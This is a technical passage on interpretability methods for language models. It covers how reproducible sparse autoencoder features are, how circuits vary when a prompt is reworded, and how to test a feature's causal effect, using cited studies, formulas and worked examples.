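They also reproduced the effect on artificial data with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run but the 20 only about a quarter of the time, even though they recovered the plane itself. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all the unstable features in a language model.

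The shared subspace in GPT-2 is also large. The unstable features had an effective rank (a count of dimensions weighted by how much the directions use them) of about 450 to 500 out of the model's 768 dimensions, and the stable ones had an effective rank of about 620. The unstable subspace is therefore far too broad to serve as one node in a circuit. A circuit would need smaller groups, such as the plane in the example, and finding those in a real model is still an open problem.

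The example also shows a weakness of the cutoff. A cosine of 0.71 is just above 0.7, so the usual test would count the turned axes as the same features. Lim and colleagues checked for such false matches by comparing when stable features and their partners were active. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so most of these pairs did respond to the same tokens. They did not test whether the paired features have the same effect on the model's output.

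### Building a more stable dictionary

One can also combine the features that recur across several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from their SAEs, dropped any with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. They initialized a new SAE with these directions and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its average interpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but its scores on two tests of removing specific information fell slightly, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. An SAE started from the *least* common features did worse than one started at random. During the brief training, some of the selected features shifted to less reproducible directions, so those directions must help with reconstruction.

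Pooling requires several training runs, so other methods try to make each run more stable instead. *Aligned Training* (2026) forces each feature's encoder and decoder directions to have a dot product of 1, which improved agreement between runs for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. Archetypal SAEs restrict every direction to a weighted average of real data points. According to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), their apparent stability came from starting every run with the same decoder and from how the researchers measured stability. A fair test would start the runs with different decoders and track whether they become more similar during training.

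### Recurring features can still be compounds

A feature that appears in every training run isn't necessarily a basic unit of the model's computation. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Retraining an SAE at the same size tests only whether the set is unique.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger GPT-2 SAEs into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 features. Adding such features to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they held information the smaller SAE had missed. One of them was active on "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it.

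One test of whether features are atomic is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a large SAE. In one such test, the meta-SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, fame, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Training for sparsity favors compound features for the same reason that it encourages absorption, because one active "blue square" feature can replace separate features for "blue" and "square".

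The breakdown is approximate, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Still, two SAEs of the same size could have identical features, including the Einstein feature, while a smaller SAE had only the parts of that feature. The number of nodes in a circuit therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

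### What to do with a circuit

Keeping only the recurring features makes sense if the aim is a list of parts that other researchers can find again. Three runs are a rough filter, because a feature that reappears in each run with probability 0.7 will be in both of the other two runs 49% of the time. The researcher should move the contributions of the discarded features into the circuit's error node instead of deleting them, so that the circuit still accounts for the whole activation.

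Lim and colleagues offer a way to screen features without retraining every new SAE. They predicted stability from six statistics of a single run, with an AUROC of 0.869. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear after retraining, the opposite of what they had expected. Fitting the predictor still requires training several SAEs once, and its accuracy fell when they applied it to a different family of models.

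If unstable features matter in the circuit, the researcher can treat those that span a common subspace as one node and ablate their contributions together. This loses the features' individual labels but avoids claims that depend on the particular directions one SAE learned. The grouping must also be checked against a second SAE, because Gerasimov and colleagues showed agreement only for the unstable features as a whole.

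The most direct test is to trace the circuit again with a second SAE, trained from a different random start and preferably with the training text in a different order. A claim about the model's own parts probably needs this test. Two SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection won't do, because its developers told Paulo and Belrose they had used the same random seed for all of them. If the second circuit has different nodes but ablating the corresponding groups has the same effect, the researcher can make a claim about the subspace. If the effects also differ, the claim should name the SAE.

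## Whether the circuit survives a change of wording

Rewording a prompt can change the circuit a researcher traces with the same SAE, even when every feature in the original circuit is still active. The circuit also depends on how the features are connected, which output the researcher traces back from, and how the tracing method scores each part.

### What can change when the features stay active

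In an attribution graph, one feature's direct influence on another is its activation times a weight, and the weight depends partly on how strongly attention links their tokens on that prompt. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 on two wordings of a prompt, but its weight on an "Austin" feature is 0.4 on the first and 0.05 on the second. Its influence falls from 2 to 0.25. If the researcher keeps only edges with an influence above 1, this edge is missing from the second circuit, even though the "Texas" feature is equally active on both wordings.

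Rewording a prompt can also change the output. After "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the next token should be "Austin", but a model asked the same thing as a question may begin its answer with "The". Graphs traced back from the next token would then explain two different words. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues traced two graphs of transcoder features for each prompt, one back from the next token and the other back from a linear classifier's score for a concept such as toxicity. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the features that appeared only in the toxicity graph lowered the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Ablating those that appeared only in the next-token graph changed the token every time but lowered the score only to 101.8. A comparison of wordings therefore needs graphs traced back from the same target,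 and a classifier's score can be that target even when the next words differ.

The circuit also depends on the tracing method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, traced circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. They used RelP and EAP-IG, a gradient method that averages over several points between two inputs. For the same model and task, the circuits from the two methods had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23. With EAP-IG alone, circuits for two *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56.

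Part of the trouble is that these scores only approximate what patching would show. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation $a$ by the average gradient $g$ over $K$ steps. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead use conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the change in that step:

$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = (a^K-a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

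Suppose an activation moves by 1, 3 and 1 in three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. Its conductance, the amount it changes the output, is 2. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient, which gives $5\times\tfrac23\approx3.33$. EAP-IG would therefore rank this connection above one with a steady gradient that changes the output by 3.

To see whether this makes circuits vary, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from each task's data and traced a circuit on each sample. Circuits found with conductance overlapped across samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, though they were not consistently more faithful. Some of the difference between two circuits can therefore come from the scoring method, even when the prompts have not been reworded.

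The remaining possibility is that the model computes its answer differently for different wordings. To test for it, a researcher has to separate this effect from the other sources of variation.

### Comparing circuits against a ceiling and a floor

The following comparison keeps the method, the target and the size of the circuit fixed.

1. Write each prompt in two wordings. Divide the prompts at random into halves A and B, keeping both wordings of a prompt in the same half.
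2. Trace a circuit for each wording on each half, which gives four circuits: 1A, 1B, 2A and 2B.
3. Compare 1A with 1B and 2A with 2B. Their average overlap is the split-half ceiling, because these circuits differ only in the prompts sampled.
4. Compare 1A with 2B and 1B with 2A. If their overlap is close to the ceiling, rewording changes the circuit little more than resampling does.
5. Trace a circuit for a different task and measure its overlap with the others as a floor.

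Comparing 1A with 2A would be easier, but these circuits share their subject matter, so they can overlap more than circuits from different halves. The result could then exceed the ceiling.

Nodes and edges need separate scores, since the same nodes can connect in different ways. If a rewording moves "Dallas" from the seventh token to the third, an edge labelled by position will look new even if its function hasn't changed. To avoid this, one can match positions by their role in the sentence or ignore them.

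Random circuits give a second, lower floor. If each circuit contains a share $p$ of the model's edges, two random ones have an expected overlap of about

$$J_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its attention heads and MLPs, so two random circuits of 1,000 edges would overlap by less than 0.02. The baseline can be much higher when the two circuits come from different tasks, as with Li and Subramani's figure of 0.56.

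### Rewording the instructions to a judge

The clearest evidence for agreement comes from language models that grade text. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced edges between attention heads and MLPs, so these results concern model components rather than SAE features. Each prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Three of the tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, how similar two sentences are, and whether one sentence follows from another.

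They tried two changes of wording on these tasks, in two models. The smaller change reworded only the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". The larger one also renamed labels in the prompt, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:". They took token positions into account when ranking edges but not when comparing circuits.

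The table gives the edge overlap, in per cent, for circuits made from the 100 highest-ranked edges.

| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6 | 67.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75.2 | 59.6 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 61.7 | 74.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, grammar | 34.9 | 56.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, similarity | 77.2 | 59.4 | 45.6 |
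| Gemma 3 12B, entailment | 64.8 | 53.6 | 43.1 |

Circuits found before and after rewording the instruction overlapped by 62% on average, compared with 65% for circuits found on two halves of the data. For entailment in Qwen2.5-7B, with 200-edge circuits, the overlap after rewording was 74.9%, above the split-half ceiling of 65 to 70%. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording changes a circuit about as much as resampling does.

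That conclusion is reasonable for the average, but the ceiling is probably too low. Each half contained fewer than 100 pairs of prompts, which makes its circuit noisier than one traced on all the data. The reworded prompts also seem to have kept the same sentences for judging, so their circuits shared some sampling error. Both differences favour the reworded circuits, yet these circuits still fell 8 to 18 points short of the ceiling in four of the six cases.

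Renaming the labels had a larger effect, reducing the average overlap to 42%. Circuits for different judging tasks overlapped by 24 to 49%, so by this measure relabelling the prompt changed the circuit almost as much as switching tasks. The nodes were more stable than the connections between them. Node overlap was mostly between 45 and 65% after the labels changed, with one value of 38.5%.

Switching the tracing method changed the circuits about as much as renaming the labels did. When Feldhus and colleagues replaced ordinary gradients with the rules used in RelP, the new circuits shared an average of 42% of their edges with the old ones. In a smaller comparison with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and tests the result, the overlap was 2 to 5%.

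They also compared rating prompts with prompts that asked for a yes-or-no answer or another label. In Gemma 3 12B's grammar circuits, three attention heads appeared in both circuits, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the yes-or-no circuit. They suggest that a shared part of the circuit makes the judgement and separate parts turn it into an answer.

Feldhus and colleagues tested whether the shared components' activations were interchangeable between formats by copying them from a prompt with a high rating into a yes-or-no prompt that the model had answered negatively. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer became positive at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks. In Gemma 3 12B, the rate ranged from zero to 50%. Components can therefore recur in both circuits without their activations being interchangeable. They attribute the failures mainly to the output stage, but acknowledge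 that the shared components' activations may also depend on the format.

### Sentence templates that use different circuits

Wu and colleagues found much less agreement when they changed the sentence structure. They took 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts from different templates and traced a separate circuit of edges between components for each. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits from different groups. Sampling noise can't explain that pattern, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group.

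The templates were not paraphrases, though. One prompt begins "The senators like to watch television shows and", where the next verb should agree with "senators". Another begins "The teachers the parent", where it should agree with "parent", not "teachers". Finding the subject is a different problem in the two sentences, so a model might reasonably use different parts for it. Wu and colleagues also report template-dependent circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), where the model completes sentences like "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of those templates differ mainly in which name comes first.

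They argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in countless templates. Their evidence shows that a circuit found on one template can fail to describe another, but it doesn't show how many distinct circuits there are. If two circuits covered a thousand templates, a complete description would still be practical.

Circuits for different templates sometimes overlap more than this. In a model trained on code, Wu and colleagues compared templates in which the model had to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Circuits containing 5.2% of the edges had an average overlap of 0.37 across templates, compared with about 0.03 for random circuits of that size. In a comparable model trained to have mostly zero weights, the overlap was 0.31. Making the model sparse therefore did not make the templates' circuits more alike, even though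 it can make each circuit smaller.

### Changing the example but not the task

Li and Subramani's results include the most direct evidence on residual stream SAE features. Instead of rewording prompts, they compared the circuits for individual examples of a task. They put a feature in the task circuit if it appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits, then calculated how much of each example's circuit these shared features made up. They call this share reuse:

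$$\text{reuse}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|},$$

where $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$ and $S$ is the task circuit.

In Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was 17.3% for SAE features and 9.4% for neurons. For attention heads and MLP blocks, it was 91 to 100% on every task. Feature reuse ranged from 2 to 5% on Boolean logic and two sets of science questions to 41% on addition. Differences in token position can't explain the low figures, because the method adds up each unit's scores over all positions. Larger SAEs, tested on the three tasks with the highest reuse, did not increase it.

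A feature circuit traced on one example is a poor guide to the next, even when the wording stays the same. If two addition problems in the same wording share few features, then finding few shared features between two wordings is no evidence that the change of wording caused the difference.

The circuits built from larger components were consistent but hardly specific to their task. Ablating a task's own component circuit hurt performance on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit. With SAE features, ablating the task's own circuit did more damage, by an average of 28.3% of the original accuracy. A researcher who chose large components could therefore get a very stable circuit that mostly shows which parts the model needs for every task.

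The features that recurred across examples were not always the important ones. On the IOI task, 256 features appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. Ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top-ranked features from each example's own circuit greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encoded the sentence template, while the features that selected the name differed between examples. Selecting features because they recur in one template could therefore favour those that will not appear in the circuit when the template changes. On the addition task, however, ablating the shared features reduced accuracy to zero.

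### Using one wording's circuit on another

Two circuits can share few edges and still produce the same behaviour. A more direct test than comparing edges is to trace a circuit on one wording, run it on another and measure how much of the model's performance it recovers.

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) trace edges between attention heads and MLPs for a single prompt at a time. On one IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, the circuit traced on the prompt itself failed to reproduce the model's answer, but small circuits traced on some of its paraphrases succeeded. Wu and Barez attribute the failure to noisy gradients and to scoring each edge separately, without considering how edges combine.

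Noise appears to be a general problem. With 1,000 edges, circuits for single IOI prompts recovered on average less than half of GPT-2 small's performance, while a circuit built from scores averaged over the dataset recovered about 65%. Two wordings could therefore yield different circuits because each tracing missed different important edges, even if the model used the same method for both. However, the paraphrase result is only one case, and trying enough circuits is likely to turn up one that works.

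Wu and colleagues swapped circuits between the prompts about senators and teachers. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126, sharing about 164 edges, compared with about 17 expected by chance. They measured the probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
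| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

When run with the other prompt's circuit, the model kept much of its behaviour on the senators prompt, despite the low overlap. On the teachers prompt, it instead preferred the wrong verb form, which Wu and colleagues interpret as the circuit acting opposite to the intended direction.

A simpler explanation is that the circuit transmits nothing useful. In this test, every edge outside the circuit keeps its value from a contrasting prompt, here "The teachers the parents", for which the other verb form is correct. A circuit that transmitted nothing would therefore give the wrong form too. To tell a useless circuit from a harmful one, we would need the score for the contrasting prompt alone.

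Faithfulness is also unstable on single prompts, because it divides by the difference between the model's scores on the original and contrasting prompts. If the model hardly distinguishes them, even a tiny error gives an extreme value. Wu and Barez avoid this with a score that stays between 0 and 1. Let $m(q)$ and $m(q')$ be the model's scores on the two prompts and $m_C(q)$ the circuit's score on the original. Then

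$$\text{NDF}=1-\min\left(\left|\frac{m(q)-m_C(q)}{m(q)-m(q')}\right|,\,1\right).$$

A circuit that overshoots the model's score now loses as much as one that falls equally short of it.

Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects across prompts before dividing the circuit's total by the full model's. Suppose the full model's effect is 0.50 on one wording and 0.01 on another, and the circuit's effects are 0.45 and 0.03. The separate faithfulness scores are 0.9 and 3.0, and their average of 1.95 is meaningless. Dividing the totals gives $0.48/0.51\approx0.94$. The wording with the larger effect dominates this ratio, so a researcher interested in the other wording should also report its raw error.

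### Comparing groups of features

Comparing circuits feature by feature can also miss agreement between groups of features. If one wording activates a general feature for Texas and another activates a more specific one, the circuits share neither feature but may have the same structure.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group cross-layer transcoder features by how they respond to four or five additional prompts. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one feature was most active at "is", so it could be mistaken for a feature that tracks that word. On the additional prompts it was most active at "is", "as" or "the", always just before "capital", so they labelled it a feature that makes the model output "capital". Comparing features only at fixed tokens would miss that this one plays the same role across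 prompts.

From the 1,182 features for the Dallas prompt, the researchers kept 458 and sorted them into eight groups. They then tested groups of this kind by suppressing one state's groups and strengthening another's. Across 2,450 pairs of states, the model gave the second state's capital in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen by influence in the graph. These figures use the best result for each pair from a search over intervention strengths and, for the labelled groups, over which groups to use.

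The groups worked across many cities and states, but the main sentence stayed the same. The instructions for writing additional prompts also specified the same surface structure with different entities. The result is good evidence that grouping captures roles shared across facts, but weaker evidence that the same groups would appear after a full paraphrase.

Palit and colleagues found a similar pattern in their graphs for concepts. Graphs for different prompts about the same concept diverged at the periphery but shared a core of transcoder features that was active from early layers onward. The prompts differed in content as well as wording, so the core survived a broader change than rewording. Some of the core could still be features that are active on almost any sentence. Comparing it with the core for an unrelated concept would show how much is specific to the concept.

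### Pooling scores over phrasings

One can build a single circuit by combining each feature's scores across wordings, rather than tracing a separate circuit for each wording. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) includes a tool for this in its method for finding features related to a fact. Friedman and Song edit a model's weights so that, for example, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then compare the graphs of transcoder features before and after the edit. The tool pools a feature's score over rephrasings of the same fact, but they released it without evaluating it.

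The main experiments show why such a comparison needs a floor, a measure of how much features change even when the edit should not affect them. Across 500 edited facts, 94.4% of the features in the new graphs counted as having appeared after the edit. Friedman and Song measured the floor on prompts about other subjects, and only 14.0% of features changed by more than that.

The result of pooling depends on how much a high score on one phrasing can make up for low scores on others. A power mean makes this choice explicit. For non-negative scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and an exponent $p$, it is

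$$M_p=\left(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p=1$ gives the ordinary average, so a feature that scores 4 on each of three phrasings gets the same value as one that scores 12 on one phrasing and 0 on the other two.

| Scores | $p=1/2$ | $p=1$ | $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 1.33 | 4 | 6.93 |

The two features have the same ordinary average. An exponent of 1/2 ranks the steady one higher, which is useful for finding features that matter in every phrasing. An exponent of 2 ranks the feature with one high score higher, which is useful for catching features that matter in even one phrasing. The scores must not be negative, so a researcher would usually take absolute values first. That would hide cases where a feature raises the probability of the answer in one phrasing and lowers it in another.

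If a model uses different mechanisms on two templates, no exponent can combine them into one circuit. Suppose feature X scores 6 on one template and 0 on the other, feature Y scores 0 and 6, and feature Z scores 2 on both. Their ordinary averages are 3, 3 and 2. With a cutoff of 2.5, the circuit contains X and Y, which never contribute on the same template, and omits Z, the only feature used in both. With $p=1/2$, X and Y fall to 1.5 and Z stays at 2. A cutoff between those values keeps only Z and omits the strongest feature for each template.

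The split-half comparison shows when this is likely. If circuits agree well within each template but hardly at all between templates, averaging over both would blend two mechanisms, and each template needs its own circuit. If they agree poorly even within a template, noise is the more likely problem, and averaging over more prompts should help. Faithfulness alone can't reveal the blend, because a circuit containing both mechanisms may reproduce the model's behaviour on every prompt. Ablation can, because removing X should affect only the first template and removing Y only the second.

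Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would separate different mechanisms, but it would also make the circuit stable by definition, since any wording that changed the circuit would count as a different task. The definition is useful only if a researcher can predict which new wordings belong to the set, and that prediction has to be tested on templates that were not used to form the set.

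## Testing what stable and unstable features cause

A feature can stay active on every wording of a request and still have little effect on the answer. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found this among features that seemed to start translation in two of Google's instruction-tuned models. In each model, 22 features recurred across four combinations of languages, but only one worked consistently as a switch for translation. A stability check therefore needs a follow-up intervention, and the check's result affects how to interpret that intervention.

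### Recurring features and the translation switch

The models were Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, with public residual stream SAEs of about 16,000 features per layer. The four settings were English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, Chinese to Japanese with English instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with Chinese instructions.

A feature had to pass two tests on 98 examples per setting. First, at a token such as the last one before the source text, it had to be active in more than 60% of cases, have a mean activation above 10, and rank among the 50 strongest features. Second, ablating it had to change the model's hidden state in nearly the same direction every time, with one direction accounting for at least 95% of the variance in the changes.

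Nguyen and colleagues then used 862 new examples to test the 22 features that had passed in all four settings. They either set each feature's activation to zero or doubled it at the last token of the prompt. They compared the translations using COMET, an automatic quality score. The unedited models scored between 63 and 78. The table gives the range of score changes across the four settings for two features from each model.

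| Model | Layer and feature | Change when doubled | Change when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 10, 5717 | +2.33 to +5.22 | −5.85 to −0.49 |
| Gemma 2 | 25, 348 | −19.72 to −1.96 | −12.07 to +2.96 |
| Gemma 3 | 20, 2456 | +0.59 to +2.23 | −4.15 to −3.29 |
| Gemma 3 | 12, 273 | −6.41 to −1.39 | −19.72 to −10.49 |

Doubling a translation switch should raise the score, and ablating the switch should lower it. Feature 5717 in Gemma 2 and feature 2456 in Gemma 3 had both effects in all four settings. Across 23 settings, some with Arabic, Russian or Vietnamese, the only exception was Arabic to English with Arabic instructions in Gemma 3. In Gemma 2, 35.6% of the English-to-Chinese outputs were not translations into Chinese. Doubling the feature lowered that share to 21.9%, and ablating the feature raised it to 52.9%.

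Some of the other features had large effects too. Translation in Gemma 3 got much worse without feature 273, but it also got worse when the feature was doubled, so the feature may do something that many tasks need. Six more features in Gemma 3 had effects with the expected sign in all eight comparisons, though most of the changes were less than one point. The study therefore shows that recurrence is a poor guide to what a feature does, but not that the other 21 features do nothing.

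Nguyen and colleagues also doubled the activation of 20 features that had passed in the English-to-Chinese setting but not in all four. The best of these raised the score by 0.65, compared with 4.61 for the switch, so requiring features to pass in all four settings had not excluded a stronger candidate. Amplification usually helped most at two to three times the normal activation. Doubling Gemma 2's switch hardly affected summaries or the recognition of names. This is weak evidence that the feature is specific to translation, because the model's summaries were already so poor (0.007 to 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1).

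The researchers edited one feature at a time, so some of the 21 may matter in combination. They also found the features at several boundary tokens but edited them only at the last token of the prompt. Editing a feature that is usually inactive there would have almost no average effect, even if the feature mattered at an earlier token.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

To attribute a change in the output to a feature, one has to edit that feature and leave the rest of the activation alone. Let $h$ be the residual stream vector, $z$ its sparse code, $D$ the matrix of feature directions and $b$ the decoder's constant term. Since the reconstruction is imperfect, $h = b + Dz + e$, where $e$ is the error. If a researcher changes the code to $z'$ and puts $b + Dz'$ back into the model, the edit also deletes $e$. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic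 Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the edit that avoids this:

$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z'-z).$$

With a single feature set to zero, this is the subtraction given earlier for ablation.

Suppose replacing $h$ with its reconstruction lowers the correct token's logit, the raw score the model turns into a probability, by 0.5. Removing the feature lowers it by another 0.2. If an edit leaves out the reconstruction error, the feature will appear to lower the logit by 0.7. We can detect this mistake with a null edit, $z' = z$, which should change nothing but here lowers the logit by 0.5.

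Another option is to use the reconstruction in both runs, with the feature included in one and removed in the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses this method when comparing a feature's effects across contexts. The two runs then differ only in the feature, but later layers receive reconstructed activations in both and may respond differently than they would to the originals. The error-preserving edit is therefore better for claims about the original model.

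Neither method guarantees that the model would ever produce the edited activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed the answer through a normally dormant pathway. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation has two parts, $(u, v)$, where $u$ tracks a concept but has no effect on later layers, and $v$ affects the output but is normally 0. The activation is $(-1, 0)$ on one prompt and $(1, 0)$ on another. The difference between them is $(2, 0)$, and its component along the diagonal is $(1, 1)$. If a researcher adds only that component to the first activation, the result is $(0, 1)$. The output changes because $v$ is now 1, although it was 0 on both prompts.

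One safeguard is to check whether the later features that respond to the edit also differ between the two unedited prompts, which they wouldn't in this example.

### Comparing with random features

Removing almost anything from the residual stream changes the output a little, so a feature's effect has to be compared with a baseline. For each task, Hoang and colleagues selected features of Gemma 2 2B that were active on at least 90% of the examples. They ablated these features together, keeping the reconstruction error. They then did the same with 20 random sets of features, matched for size and for how often and how strongly the features were active.

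One task asked the model to apply arbitrary labels to groups of words. Ablating nine features from a TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the random sets left it at 93.6% on average. On a copying task with a ReLU SAE, accuracy was 95.7% after ablating the stable features and 98.3% on average after ablating the random sets. The stable features in both tasks had passed the same strict stability test, but ablating them reduced accuracy far more in the labeling task.

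Random *directions* can test whether the size of an edit alone explains the damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied three features related to philosophical language in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe, intact, but suppressing all three produced sentences with placeholders instead of content. A strict detector found such placeholders in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers added random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount.

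These edits were large, making the vectors about 50% longer, and even the random directions reduced the variety of words in the output by a third. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared the kind of damage as well as its amount. Their result also shows why ablating one feature without effect is weak evidence that the feature has no role, since related features may compensate.

Neither comparison tests whether training found better features than chance would. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting directions, with a cosine of at least 0.8. One test was to edit a fact, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak. The restricted SAEs scored 0.73, ordinary SAEs 0.72, and SAEs with completely fixed random directions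 0.57 to 0.62.

The near tie doesn't show that training is useless, because a cosine of 0.8 still leaves room for a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. The lower scores of the fixed directions suggest that training helps. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the tests, not judging SAEs. The test also trains a mask to choose which features to edit, and with tens of thousands to choose from, even random directions offer many useful combinations. A successful edit of this kind is therefore poor evidence that the individual features are the model's own parts.

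### Choosing the token to ablate

A feature may be active at dozens of tokens in a collection of texts, and researchers commonly measure its effect where it is most active. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) points out that the place of measurement then depends on the SAE. To test how this affects results, Noël trained six TopK SAEs on each of two Gemma models. All six started from the same random values, so that feature 4,012 in one corresponded to feature 4,012 in the others, but each was trained with different settings, such as a lower learning rate.

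Only 13.9% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% in Gemma 3 1B were most active on the same token in two SAEs. Noël then ablated the features and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. When Noël chose tokens separately for each SAE, 7.6% of the variance in Gemma 2 and 11.9% in Gemma 3 seemed to come from SAEs disagreeing about the same feature. Using the same tokens for all six SAEs reduced those shares to 0.0% and 2.4%. Another reasonable rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 6.3% for Gemma 3, so the size of the reduction depends partly on the rule.

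The effect of a single feature in a single SAE also varied from token to token, and this variation made up 67.4% of the total. Using more text doesn't solve the problem, because it adds places where the maximum could fall. When Noël used sixteen times as much text, agreement on which token had the maximum fell from 18.1% to 10.0% in Gemma 2.

Rewording can cause the same problem with just one SAE. A feature might be most active at "jacket" in one version of a request and at "return" in another. Ablating it at "jacket" in the first and "return" in the second could have different effects even if the feature did the same thing at each token in both versions. The researcher should therefore choose the token by its role in the sentence before looking at the activations, as in the stability test.

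The size of the edit matters too, because ablating a strongly active feature removes more from the residual stream. Noël compared rarely active features from a trained SAE with similarly rare ones from a randomised SAE. Ablating the trained features had 0.68 times the effect of ablating the randomised ones, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of change in the residual stream. The raw effect is the right measure of how much a feature contributed to an answer. When a feature has less effect on a new wording, dividing by the size of the edit shows whether the model became less sensitive to the feature or the feature was only less active.

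Whether a feature matters can also depend on the type of SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared two types on Gemma 2 2B, using features tied to individual tokens. The two types gave matching results for 93% of code and mathematics tokens but for only 29% of function words, such as "the" and "of".

### How steady the effect is

Two features can have the same average effect even if one always helps the answer and the other sometimes harms it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measures steadiness by comparing the change in all the logits in each context, $\Delta_i$, with the average change $\bar\Delta$:

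$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(\Delta_i,\bar\Delta)\big| .$$

The absolute value counts opposite changes as consistent, so Duan also reports a version without it.

In each of four models, Duan added the directions of 300 features and scored how steady their effects were. A second score was the number of later features that changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the logits. Duan then tried to predict both scores from statistics that require no intervention, such as how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary. The table compares the features that each model's main predictor rated cleanest and messiest, tested on new contexts.

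| Model | Steadiness, cleanest | Steadiness, messiest | Side effects, cleanest | Side effects, messiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The prediction worked for both scores in GPT-2, for steadiness in Pythia, and for side effects in Gemma and Llama. This is good enough to shortlist features, but they still need the causal test. In the two larger models, even the features rated cleanest changed the logits very differently from one context to another. In some contexts the feature had been inactive, so the scores measure the effect of adding its direction, which may differ from what the feature contributes when it is naturally active.

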